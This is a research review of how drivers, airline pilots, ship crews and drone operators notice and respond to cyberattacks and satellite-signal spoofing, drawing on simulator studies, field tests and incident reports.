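In *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst followed up the 2019 study by testing two remedies, training and in-car warnings. They divided 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 into four groups of eight, which received training, warnings, both or neither. The training was a 10-to-15-minute slide presentation with real examples, practice questions and much the same advice as Lanigan's later procedure. The warnings, a spoken message and a dashboard symbol, came about five seconds after each attack began.

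Every driver faced three attacks in the same order on a simulated 35 mph road. First, a siren sounded with no emergency vehicle in sight. On the next drive, the check-engine and airbag lights flickered. On the last, an experimenter took control and made the car weave between lanes. Each attack lasted two to four seconds. The table gives mean speeds before and after the attack. Each column covers 16 people, and everyone appears in two columns.

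| Attack | Untrained | Trained | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False siren | 41 to 34 mph | 39 to 26 mph | 40 to 31 mph | 40 to 30 mph |
| Dashboard lights | 40 to 39 mph | 38 to 32 mph | 39 to 35 mph | 39 to 36 mph |
| Forced lane change | 39 to 29 mph | 39 to 25 mph | 39 to 29 mph | 39 to 24 mph |

Training made drivers slow significantly more only for the dashboard lights, which untrained drivers almost ignored. Warnings made them slow significantly more only for the forced lane change. Everybody slowed for the siren, but drivers should slow for a real ambulance too, so slowing doesn't show that they suspected an attack.

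The wording of the warnings may explain why they helped in only one drive. During the lane change, the voice said "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over". For the siren and the lights, it said only that comfort and convenience might suffer and that the driver might be distracted. Wang and colleagues infer from the stronger overall effect of training that people need an explanation as well as an instruction. They may be right, but only one of their three warnings contained an instruction, and that warning had a clearer effect on speed than training had in the same drive. Lanigan's results also suggest that drivers mostly need to know what to do.

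Training also had a drawback. Trained drivers checked their mirrors or changed their grip on the wheel less often than untrained drivers, on average 4.6 times against 8.3 after the siren and 1.8 against 5.2 after the lane change. They also spent more of the time braking hard. The slides had told them to check their surroundings, but they seem to have slowed down without doing so first, which could cause a rear-end collision on a busy road.

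Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, a thesis from Old Dominion University, found better results for attention using the same teaching method, in which learners make mistakes, learn how to avoid them and then practise until they master the task. In a simulator, the trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily than a comparison group that took a placebo course, so the benefit did not come merely from having a lesson. The two findings may be compatible, since a driver can study a suspicious dashboard and still neglect the mirrors.

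In *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*, Fangda Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) timed the Massachusetts drivers' first reactions from video and found that trained drivers reacted about nine seconds sooner. However, a glance at the dashboard counted as a reaction to the siren and the lights, while only pulling over counted in the lane-change drive, so the nine-second difference combines measures of attention and action. In the first few seconds after the siren or the lights began, before any warning, drivers slowed little or not at all.

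The attacks were mild, the participants were young, and after the siren they could guess that something else would happen. Wang and colleagues expect older, more experienced drivers to benefit more from training. Age did not significantly predict stopping among Lanigan's drivers, some of whom were in their sixties, but this doesn't settle the question. The Massachusetts team trained participants immediately before the drives, so the results don't show whether the training would still help a month later.

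### Why professionals did better without a warning

Five of Lanigan's six uninformed professionals stopped. Across all groups, professionals released the accelerator only about four seconds sooner than ordinary drivers, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.42), so faster reactions do not seem to be the main reason. As in Aliebrahimi's experiment, the larger difference was in what people did after they noticed something was wrong.

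Lanigan thinks the professionals fell back on their training for severe malfunctions, which in effect gave them a procedure they could follow without working out whether the cause was an attack. The results for ordinary drivers support this, because three written steps were enough for them to stop as often as the professionals and travel slightly less far. Lanigan also measured sweating, a sign of stress, with a wristband and found no significant difference between the groups, so there is no evidence that the procedure worked by keeping people calm.

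Familiarity with trucks is another possible explanation. Some of the ordinary drivers had never driven a truck before that day. They may not have known which lights were serious, or may have assumed that an old research vehicle often behaved like this. If so, professionals might lose much of their advantage in a family car. Professionals may also be more used to answering to an employer for damage to a vehicle. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because Lanigan could choose which drivers were warned, but not which were professionals. Eight of his 19 professionals were firefighters, who drill far more than most people who drive for a living. The uninformed group included only six professionals, so the rate would have fallen from 83% to 67% if one more had driven on.

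### When the car asks the driver to take over

Some automated cars use a sound, vibration or message, called a *take-over request*, to prompt the driver to resume control. In experiments, drivers typically respond within a few seconds. At 40 mph, a car travels 54 metres in three seconds, a tenth of the 542 metres it would travel in the mean response time of Lanigan's uninformed group.

The comparison is loose. Take-over time usually runs from the request until the driver steers, brakes or otherwise takes control from the automation. Lanigan's drivers were already in control and only had to lift a foot, yet they took much longer on average. Lifting a foot takes a fraction of a second, so most of the delay must have come from deciding whether to do anything.

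Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* to find what makes drivers take over faster. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not using a handheld device, and when they had already experienced a take-over in the same experiment. They were also faster after a request they could hear or feel than after a purely visual request or none. In a later analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, take-over alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter take-over times.

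A request helps the driver through several links of the override chain at once by attracting attention, establishing that the problem is serious and specifying what to do. During an attack, the driver may not get one, because the car may not have detected the attack or an attacker who controls the warning system could block the request. The Massachusetts warnings worked only because the experimenters knew when the attack had begun. A real car would have to detect the attack within about five seconds and send the warning through an independent channel.

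Published take-over times also make drivers look somewhat better than they are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that participants knew they were in an experiment, that very few of the studies used trucks, and that the analysis covered how quickly people took over but not how well. They add that averages hide the slowest drivers, who matter most because collisions are outliers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread. If drivers are slower on average without a take-over request, some will probably be very slow, like those in Lanigan's study who never fully released the accelerator.

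An attacker could also send false warnings. TRB's *Investigating Driver Behavior Under Cyberattacks in Connected Vehicle Environments* describes planned simulator experiments at Morgan State and Clemson universities with false blind-spot warnings and falsified traffic-signal information. These attacks will be harder for drivers to recognise than a dashboard full of flashing lights, because a believable false warning looks like normal operation.

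## Do pilots and ship crews notice false signals?

Airline pilots in a simulator usually noticed false signals when they could check them against something else, such as the view of the runway. The crew of a yacht in the Mediterranean did not notice a slowly growing error in their satellite position, although they knew a test was under way. The controls worked throughout both experiments, but the pilots and crew had to decide which instruments to believe, and some of their most sensible responses had drawbacks.

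In *spoofing*, an attacker sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real, which creates a false view. *Jamming* drowns out the real signals and usually causes a loss of view.

### Thirty pilots and three false signals

In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues from Oxford University and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, tested 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320. Each pilot flew the same half-hour route four times, alone, in a simulator running on two gaming computers. The first flight was for practice, and each of the others contained one attack. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks on aircraft electronics, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

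One attack set off the ground-proximity warning, which sounds when the aircraft seems to be approaching the ground too fast and pilots need to pull up. Another triggered the collision-avoidance system, which announces nearby traffic and then, if the other aircraft comes closer, orders a climb or descent that pilots must begin within seconds. The last falsified the *glide path*, a radio signal from beside the runway that guides aircraft down at the right angle. Many pilots responded by *going around*, or abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again.

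| Attack | First response | Switched the system off | Felt the aircraft was less safe | Would do the same in a real aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False ground-proximity warning | 20 went around, 10 landed | 12 | 14 | 27 |
| False collision alerts | 29 obeyed the orders, 1 did not | 11 | 28 | 30 |
| False glide path | 26 went around, 4 landed | Not applicable | 19 | 28 |

The ground-proximity alarm sounded 450 to 500 feet above the ground, shortly before landing. Most of the pilots who abandoned the landing were climbing before they had descended another 100 feet, which takes less than nine seconds at a normal rate of 700 feet a minute. They described the decision as automatic. They could fall back on a practised response, as Lanigan suspected his professional drivers could.

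Seven of the ten pilots who landed had recognised the alarm as false, and five of those seven felt able to ignore it because the weather was good. When the alarm returned on the second approach, 19 of the remaining 20 pilots landed. Eleven of them had switched the system off, and eight landed with the alarm still sounding. The last pilot switched the system off and landed on the third attempt.

The false collision alerts were harder to deal with. The researchers tried to trigger ten per flight, and the pilots followed an average of 4.5 instructions to climb or descend before switching the system to only announce traffic. Most realised that the other aircraft did not exist. The supposed traffic behaved oddly, air traffic control could not see it, and the instructions came far too often. Some pilots said they normally received one such instruction a year at most.

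Even when pilots recognised the collision alerts as false, they had no checklist for how to respond. By the end of the flight, 15 pilots had set the system to announcements only, 11 had switched it off and four had left it fully on. Six made extra avoiding manoeuvres, such as climbing above their planned altitude. The paper's table of responses lists two pilots as returning to the departure airport, but its discussion of costs gives the number as four.

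The false glide path did not set off an alarm. It led to a point about two kilometres beyond the proper landing point, so the aircraft was about 107 metres too high all the way down. On average, the 26 pilots who went around did so at 930 feet, a little over a minute before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed fine at first. The problem became clearer when they saw the lights beside the runway, which show two red and two white on the correct path and four white when the aircraft is too high. The four who landed could see the runway well enough to correct their height by eye.

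Pilots could use the lights as an independent source of information, but only when the weather was clear enough to see them. Some pilots pointed out that a false path ending short of the runway would be much more dangerous, because the approach could look normal until very late.

For their next approach, nine of the 26 pilots used satellite navigation, eight kept the left-right guidance from the same landing system, six flew by eye, two asked for radar guidance from the ground and one used another radio beacon. Any of these could work against this attack, but satellite navigation would have been a bad choice if the attacker had also been spoofing satellite signals.

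### When the sensible response has a cost

Going around is the safest response to a ground-proximity warning that might be real, but an attacker who wants to disrupt an airport can exploit it. By Smith and colleagues' figures, a Boeing 737-800 burns an extra 127 kg of fuel abandoning the landing and 230 kg on the second approach, which together cost about $216 at January 2019 prices. The delay costs more than the fuel. A pilot who is low on fuel may have only one more attempt at landing, and the UK's aviation regulator puts the cost of diverting to another airport at £10,000 to £80,000.

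Obeying a false collision alert can also cause injuries, because passengers and cabin crew may be out of their seats when the aircraft suddenly climbs. The climb may bring it close to a real aircraft, whose own collision-avoidance system then alerts its crew to manoeuvre as well. Smith and colleagues worried that one false alert could set off a chain of such alerts, though they simulated only one aircraft at a time.

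Pilots who switch the system off avoid these problems but lose its protection. An earlier version of the study, *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), reports that this happened in 38% of cases, which matches 23 of the 60 flights with false alarms (12 with the ground-proximity warning and 11 with the collision-avoidance system). The pilots who silenced the ground-proximity warning had reasons to. Most were sure of their position, the land around the airport was mostly flat, and some had flown there before. The same decision would be much riskier in mountains or fog.

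Pilots may still distrust a warning system after the attack on it ends. None of the pilots who answered the question said they would trust the ground-proximity warning later in the same flight. One pilot described the collision alerts as "crying wolf", because a pilot could come to disbelieve them while still having to obey them. Smith and colleagues did not follow the false alerts with a real one, so they did not measure how often pilots would have missed it, but a pilot who had switched the system off would not have heard it.

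Whether to keep obeying depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the harm from ignoring a real one, and c the harm from obeying. Obeying makes sense when

p × L > c

If a mid-air collision is a million times as bad as an unnecessary climb, a pilot should obey an alert even if only one in 100,000 is real. Three of the four pilots who left the system fully on seem to have reasoned this way. They believed the alerts were false but thought turning the system down was too risky.

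However, the harm from obeying, c, rises as the alerts continue. Each manoeuvre distracts the pilot from flying and carries a small chance of meeting a real aircraft, so c may not be a million times smaller than L. The 26 pilots who turned the system down or off judged that the distraction had become the greater danger. Half the pilots turned it down to announcements, which was a reasonable compromise because they would still have heard about real traffic without having to follow every order.

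All 30 pilots found the scenarios useful, and 28 thought that simulator training for such attacks could be valuable. Some warned that the training could also teach pilots to ignore or distrust equipment that is nearly always right. Smith and colleagues suggest adding attacks to the simulator sessions that airline pilots already attend once or twice a year, and explaining how each attack differs from a fault and how unlikely it is. The pilots gave their opinions in person to the researcher who had run the experiment, which probably made their answers more favourable. Nobody tested whether training improved their responses to attacks. The missing checklist for collision alerts seems the easiest problem to fix, given how much a short procedure helped Lanigan's drivers.

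### Pilots who did not expect an attack

The Oxford experiment probably overstates how well pilots recognise attacks, because the participants expected something to go wrong and a researcher explained each attack before the next flight. But the set-up also made their job harder. They flew alone, whereas an airliner normally has two pilots who can check each other's work, and the controls were not Airbus controls. Eight of the 30 felt heavily limited by these conditions, and another 18 felt somewhat limited.

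*What the Hack Happened to the Flight Deck* (Buch, Geister and colleagues, 2019) describes trials in which airline pilots accepted an invitation to the German Aerospace Center's (DLR) research simulator without knowing the real purpose. The attacks included satellite spoofing, false messages to the flight computer and a corrupted navigation database. In seven simulated flights, no pilot suspected a cyberattack.

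The pilots caught some of the effects anyway. In six flights, the database contained an approach path that would have reached the ground short of the runway. Five crews discovered the error by comparing their altitude with the published chart, as they would on a normal approach. The sixth did not check, but went around at the minimum altitude because it could not see the runway. But pilots accepted falsified data about the aircraft's balance in six flights out of seven. Updates to those data are common before take-off, and the pilots had no good way to verify them, though some said they would have looked into such a large change on a real flight.

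Seven flights are too few for reliable percentages, but they suggest that a routine cross-check can protect a crew that does not know it is under attack. Smith and colleagues also cite an earlier simulator study of attacks on ground-based navigation, which found that pilots monitored their instruments less well during an attack and that warnings helped.

### How a captain steered his own yacht off course

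At sea, a position error can grow slowly, and the crew may have nothing outside the ship to check it against. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys of the University of Texas describe how they tested this in June 2013 on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, where they had been invited to run the experiment. They sent false satellite signals from the upper deck to the antennas above the bridge, and the yacht's displayed position began to drift sideways.

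The drift looked like the effect of an ocean current, so the captain changed course, as any captain would, to bring the displayed position back to within 200 metres of the planned route. Each correction took the yacht itself farther from that route, and it ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres away.

The captain noticed a cue, judged that it mattered and took an action that worked, which is the whole override chain, but the cue was false. His correction produced the deviation the attackers wanted, although nobody had interfered with the rudder or the engine. If he had monitored the same display more carefully, he would have made the correction sooner.

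The electronic chart showed the yacht moving in a straight line. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, the false signals triggered no alarms, and the curve in the yacht's wake showed that it had turned. "The ship actually turned and we could all feel it," Todd Humphreys said. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reports instead that the crew knew what was going to happen but that the course changes were too subtle for them to detect. Both accounts may be right. The captain had just ordered a correction, so people could have felt the yacht turn without knowing that the turn was a mistake.

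The yacht's speed log, which measures speed through the water, was not working that day. A working one would probably not have helped much, because neither a speed log nor a compass can distinguish a false drift from a real current. Bhatti and Humphreys wrote software that compared both instruments with the satellite position and was limited to one false alarm a month on average. They calculated that a worst-case attack would push the ship out of a corridor extending 200 metres to each side, undetected, about 90% of the time. When they later ran the software on the yacht's recorded data, it missed the slow first stage of the attack but caught the faster second stage in time in four of five runs, which differed only in when the checks took place.

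A ship with more room is much safer. In another of their calculations, the risk was close to zero when the ship could stray seven kilometres before meeting a hazard, because a false drift must last so long that it stops looking like a current. The danger is therefore greatest in narrow waters with hidden rocks or shoals, although a crew near the coast also has more landmarks to check.

### What else a crew can check

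Radar is one of the best checks a crew has, because its echoes from coasts and buoys do not depend on satellites. If the ship is not where the chart shows it, the echoes will not line up with the charted coastline. Bhatti and Humphreys thought proper use of radar would improve security significantly, but noted that the echoes and the chart often line up poorly even without a false signal. Tides move the shoreline, and both charts and radar have errors. Many crews therefore don't overlay the radar on the chart, or would not trust a mismatch.

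Ship radar can also detect the shore only from within about 20 km, and the yacht was about 48 km (30 miles) off Italy. Comparing radar with the positions that other ships broadcast is less reliable, because those positions usually come from satellite navigation too and are easy to falsify. An echo sounder can show whether the depth matches the chart, but it measures only the depth directly below the ship, so it will not show a shoal ahead.

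Crews can also explain away the cues they do receive. In 1995, the cable to the satellite antenna came loose on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston. The navigation unit began estimating the ship's position from compass and speed data, and nobody on the bridge realised. The error grew to 31 km. Near Nantucket, the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. They still trusted the display when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and the ship ran aground minutes later.

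This is a single accident, caused by a fault rather than an attack, but it is a good example of automation bias because the navigation system had worked so well for so long that the crew believed it over a lookout. Manufacturers then made the loss of satellite signals more obvious on the bridge, and a second receiver became standard. Neither change helps much against spoofing, because the signals do not appear lost and the attacker can mislead both receivers at once.

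The better remedy is to compare readings from instruments that a single attack cannot fool all at once. Logan Scott, a signal-processing consultant quoted in Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, proposed checking satellite positions against motion sensors, atomic clocks and a ground-based radio navigation system. Tom Stansell, another consultant, suggested receivers with two antennas, which can detect a fake by comparing incoming signals. He also thought spoofing an aircraft was "close to impossible".

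### Airliners and merchant ships today

Airlines now report spoofing often. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) says that reported spoofing incidents rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reported jamming incidents by 67%. A year earlier, it had put the rise in spoofing between 2023 and 2024 at 500% (Nigerian NewsDirect, 2025). Together, the two spoofing figures would mean that reported incidents fell by about half in 2025. That is possible, but a change in the data or in how IATA counts incidents could also explain the difference, so the rise since 2023 is more certain than the fall in 2025.

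Interference has spread beyond a few war zones. IATA estimated that aircraft lost satellite navigation 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025), though the cause of a lost signal is often not spoofing. GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* reports almost 2,000 interference incidents at Indian airports since 2023.

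In a poll of 2,000 flight crew, 70% rated their concern about GPS spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme, according to RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews* (2024). The poll was part of the work behind OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), produced by a group of 950 people that included pilots, air traffic controllers and manufacturers. One reason for concern is that newer ground-proximity systems compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the terrain. A false position can make the system use the wrong part of the map, and pilots may then have to choose between obeying and ignoring an alarm, as pilots did in the Oxford simulator.

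The incident counts do not show how often crews notice spoofing, because crews do not report attacks they miss. Automatic records are better for this. Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, describe a monitor that logs symptoms of interference on Boeing aircraft and each aircraft's location at the time. Comparing such logs with crew reports would give an estimate of how many incidents crews miss.

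IATA's summary of the 51 airline accidents in 2025 does not attribute any of them to false signals, and it credits backup systems with keeping affected flights safe. A fatal crash in May 2026 involved jamming rather than false signals. A small medical plane hit a mountainside before dawn near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing all four people on board. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the US military was jamming satellite signals in the area and that pilots had been warned to expect it. Experts said the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by eye. Investigators have published only preliminary findings and have not yet determined the cause, so the crash is not evidence that jamming alone can bring down an aircraft.

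Merchant ships face the same interference. DLR's *Do not disturb!* reports that deliberate disruption of ships and aircraft is becoming more common, particularly near conflict zones, and that false signals can lead either off course. A cargo ship's crew has much the same cross-checks as the yacht's crew had, and those checks have the same weaknesses.

Better warnings may help aircraft sooner than new receivers do. In *CoSAA*, Rudnik, Dautermann and colleagues (2026) present an app that runs on the electronic devices airline pilots already carry. It detects spoofing and warns pilots before the spoofing affects the aircraft's own navigation equipment. They have tested the idea in simulation. The warning would give pilots a cue they normally lack during spoofing, and time to switch to another form of navigation. The app would need to raise few false alarms, or pilots might treat it as they treated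 the collision alerts.

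## Can a remote operator tell that a drone or driverless car has been misled?

Remote operators can usually tell that a drone is not where the map shows it, but only if something prompts them to check and the camera picture is genuine. Volunteers in experiments at Duke University judged about five in six positions correctly under those conditions. In another experiment, military officers responded more slowly and less consistently when an attack came without an alert. Staff who help driverless cars mostly respond when a car requests help, so they may never look at a car whose software has not detected a problem.

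### What the operator can't feel or hear

A pilot aboard an aircraft can feel it drop, hear the engines and look out of the window. Even on the yacht with the false satellite position, people could feel the ship turn. A drone operator at a ground station has a map, some instrument readings and perhaps live video, all of which come from the drone.

Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* describes three radio links a drone needs. One receives satellite navigation signals, another broadcasts the drone's position to nearby aircraft, and a two-way link carries the operator's commands up and the drone's data down. If an attacker falsifies only the navigation signals, the operator still has genuine video and working commands. An attacker who controls the two-way link may be able to alter the reported position, the video and the commands at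 once. Encryption can stop outsiders from forging messages on that link, but not from jamming it.

Operators usually program a drone to do something safe if the link fails, such as return to base after 30 seconds without contact. But the drone needs working navigation to find its base, so false satellite signals could lead it somewhere else.

The programmed response can also fail without any attacker. In August 2010, a software fault cut the link to a US Navy Fire Scout, a 1.4-tonne helicopter drone, and the drone did not turn back as it should have. It flew into restricted airspace around Washington before its operators, in a control room in Maryland, regained control after 30 minutes.

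In May 2012, a 150 kg reconnaissance drone in South Korea crashed into its own ground-control station, killing an engineer and injuring two operators. According to Scientific American, North Korean jamming most likely started the sequence of events, but the operators' mistakes contributed.

### The helicopter at White Sands

A month later, a University of Texas team misled a drone on purpose at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long, of a kind police forces used. It was hovering automatically about 60 feet (18 metres) up when the team sent it false satellite signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it down to compensate. A safety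 pilot took manual control just in time to stop it from hitting the ground, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012).

The safety pilot was at the site and could presumably see the drone falling. Manual control still worked because the attack had affected the drone's navigation but not its command link. Shepard and colleagues do not say what the ground-control screen showed. The autopilot was descending to correct a climb that was not happening, so a height display based on the same data would probably have shown the drone close to its assigned height as it sank. An operator with only that display would have had little reason to step in, and little time. At two metres a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, the drone would have reached the ground in nine seconds.

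The drone industry's trade association responded that a controller is always ready to intervene. Charette (2012), in *Drones and GPS Spoofing Redux*, put the association's statement to Todd Humphreys, who led the team. Humphreys answered its points about encrypted receivers and backup instruments but not the one about the controller. The test only partly supports the association, because the safety pilot knew an attack was coming. Humphreys also said that most drones did not double-check their satellite position, and that comparing it with other instruments might not expose an error that grew slowly enough.

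Some people in the industry thought the test exaggerated the danger. GPS World's *Letter to the Editor*, by the navigation specialist James Farrell, quotes the designer of the drone's navigation software as saying that an operator could have used one command from the control station to make the drone ignore satellite readings of its vertical speed, and that it would still have flown well. Farrell concluded that conditions at White Sands had not been entirely normal. Shepard and colleagues wrote that they had used the drone as sold, which fits the designer's statement if the safer setting was not the default. In any case, the setting affected only vertical movement, and the team had also made the drone move sideways.

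### The captured RQ-170

The Texas team had become interested in drones because of a real capture. In December 2011, Iranian state television showed an almost intact RQ-170 surveillance drone that the CIA had been flying. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it start flying home automatically. He said Iran then sent false satellite signals that made the drone land in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan.

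Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable. The drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts guessed that it might have switched to civilian signals when Iran jammed the military ones. In the White Sands tests, making a drone crash with false signals was not difficult, but controlling its path precisely was. This also casts doubt on the claims, because Iran's drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage.

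According to Fox News, Humphreys preferred the simpler explanation that jamming alone confused the drone until it went into a landing mode. Fox News also reported that the drone had a civilian satellite receiver, contrary to what Shepard and colleagues expected. As of July 2012, neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the loss, WNCG reported. A malfunction is also possible. Without the flight records, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so the capture doesn't prove that anyone has stolen a military drone with false signals.

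It also reveals little about whether operators can recognise a false position. If the engineer's account is true, the jamming cut the operators off before the false signals began. They would have known they had lost contact with the drone, but could not have seen where it was going or corrected its course.

The war in Ukraine has made electronic interference with drones routine. The Ukrainian air force counts both the Russian attack drones it shoots down and those that interference stops or sends off course. These counts do not show how well operators notice or correct a diversion, because many long-range attack drones follow a programmed route with no operator watching.

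### Comparing the camera with the map

The Duke experiments tested whether an operator could use a drone's camera to independently check its position. According to Duke University's project page, the simulator's map shows the position the drone reports, while the video shows the ground beneath its true position. During an attack, the map and video no longer match.

Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, report results from 36 participants. Each supervised several simulated drones and inspected targets through their cameras on two timed missions, one with a high workload and one with a low one. At random moments, the program asked them to check a drone's position. They compared its video with the map and reported whether the position was right. They made 641 such checks, using three main methods.

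| What the participant compared | Share of checks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Weighted by how often participants used each method, the error rate was about 17%. This figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, even though a missed attack lets the drone fly on to wherever the attacker is steering it, while a false alarm may lead the operator to abandon a healthy drone.

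Participants had the lowest error rate when they compared roads, but this is weak evidence that roads are the best thing to compare. If every check is treated as independent, a gap as large as the one between roads and terrain would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Participants also chose their own method, and probably used roads where the roads were distinctive. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) modelled the participants' behaviour and identified two dominant strategies, but found no significant difference in how often the two led to correct detection.

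Performance also varied considerably between sessions. In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018) report that the success rate in detecting attacks exceeded 80% in 65% of sessions, but 17% of participants lost at least one drone through wrong judgements. The results, which the researchers considered encouraging, show that untrained people can add something to automatic detection, but losing aircraft at that rate would be unacceptable for an organisation that flies drones every day.

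False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory, where attacks are much rarer. Let r be the share of checks made during an attack, h the share of attacks that the operator catches, and f the share of normal positions that the operator wrongly calls false. The chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = (h × r) / (h × r + f × (1 − r))

Suppose that an operator raises an alarm on 85% of checks made during an attack (h = 0.85) and on 15% of normal checks (f = 0.15), and that one check in 1,000 happens during an attack. These numbers are invented, though the error rates are close to Duke's. The chance that an alarm is real is then about 0.6%, or one real alarm for every 176 false ones. An operator who landed the drone after every alarm would do so needlessly on about one normal check in seven. A second alarm, from a check over different ground, would raise the chance to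 only about 3%, even if errors on the two checks were unrelated. Unless the drone is close to a hazard, the sensible response to a single mismatch is therefore something quick, such as looking again or comparing another instrument.

The program also chose when to check, which would be part of the operator's job on a real mission. The operator would have to remember to compare the picture with the map while nothing seemed wrong, and people are poor at that kind of monitoring.

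Elfar and colleagues therefore designed software that plans both the drone's route and the times of the checks. It favours routes that pass above places people are unlikely to confuse with anywhere an attacker could have taken the drone, and it limits the number of checks to avoid overloading the operator. In a simulated mission on a ten-by-ten grid, the later the first check came, the less likely the operator was to judge correctly, because the drone could have strayed to more places. The plan needed more than four checks to guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack.

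They then showed people pictures of places that a misled drone might reach on the planned route and on the shortest route. Participants with enough time found the places on the planned route easier to distinguish from the target. Those with a tight time limit showed no clear preference and said they had mostly chosen the upper picture because they had no time to inspect the lower one. Comparing images may therefore be of little use to an operator in the last seconds before a crash.

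The method also needs something recognisable below the drone, so it would work poorly over open sea or above cloud. The simulated attacker altered only the drone's position, but a real attacker might tamper with the camera too.

### When a monitor raises the alarm

In December 2014, researchers from the University of Virginia and the Georgia Tech Research Institute tested attacks on a drone and its camera during flights in Georgia. AFCEA's *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions* reports that some attacks changed the drone's route or its satellite position data, while others took control of the camera. One attack falsified the data on where the camera was pointing, so people on the ground could no longer interpret the live video. A safety team could take over the aircraft at once through a second command system.

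The researchers were testing a monitor called Sentinel, a small separate computer that compares the drone's commands with its behaviour. If the route changed without a command from the pilot, Sentinel reported a probable attack, so the operator did not have to spot the mismatch by eye. It ran on three makes of circuit board with three operating systems, so that if an attacker corrupted one part, it would disagree with the others.

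Researchers from the University of Virginia and MITRE also tried the idea in tabletop simulations with active military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The pilots found the alerts useful but did not always respond as the designers had expected. One would have ended the mission even after the system offered a repair, because another part of the attack might follow. Another wanted a security expert available during the flight. A third worried that an attacker might have compromised the monitor and that its advice would make things worse. These concerns were reasonable, and an alert that only identifies the problem does not resolve them.

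An operator can also come to depend on the monitor. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) put 32 US Air Force officers through eight scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle. When the monitor, Sentinel, raised a false alarm, the researchers classed 95.3% of the officers' responses as highly desirable. When an attack occurred without an alert, the officers grew suspicious and looked for more information, but took longer to respond. The researchers classed 17.2% of those responses as less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliance on the system.

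More suspicious officers generally responded more slowly and less well, but suspicion may not have been the cause. An attack probably made officers suspicious and also gave them a harder decision. The results suggest that false alarms were easier to handle than missed attacks, at least over a few scenarios. Officers might have responded differently after hundreds of false alarms.

Flying experience may not help much. *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Stutts, 2020) compared aviators, video gamers and people who were neither as they controlled several simulated drones. The aviators and gamers performed about equally well, and both did better than the third group. All three groups took significantly longer to respond to cyber events, and the accuracy of their responses also depended on their workload.

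An attacker can send a false warning as well as suppress a real one. In *Ghost Injection Attack on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Equipped Drones* (Alhaddad, 2021), 50 people flew a simulated drone carrying an organ to a hospital and received three false warnings of a nearby aircraft. The Estonian participants, about 40% of the group, landed the drone, while the vast majority of the others continued. Landing was the safe choice if the warning was real, but it delayed an urgent delivery if the warning was false. People who flew on may have believed the warning and decided that the organ mattered more, so they had not necessarily recognised an attack.

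### Remote help for driverless cars

Remote staff for driverless taxis usually have a narrower job than drone operators. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, said in 2024 that its staff answer questions that a car sends in a confusing situation, such as which lanes are closed. The car's software uses the answer as one input among others and keeps control of the driving.

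One person can support many cars this way. Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi business, said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, each assistant would be helping an average of 0.3 to 0.8 cars at any moment. That limits the time left for watching the other cars, which was not the assistant's main task anyway.

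This arrangement suits a car that stops because it cannot interpret a building site. It is much less suited to an attack, because the car alerts the assistant only when its software detects a difficulty. If the software classifies false inputs as normal, the assistant may get no cue. A passenger could notice sooner, because they can feel the car swerve and see the road. They could also phone the company on their own mobile, an independent channel that a cargo drone lacks.

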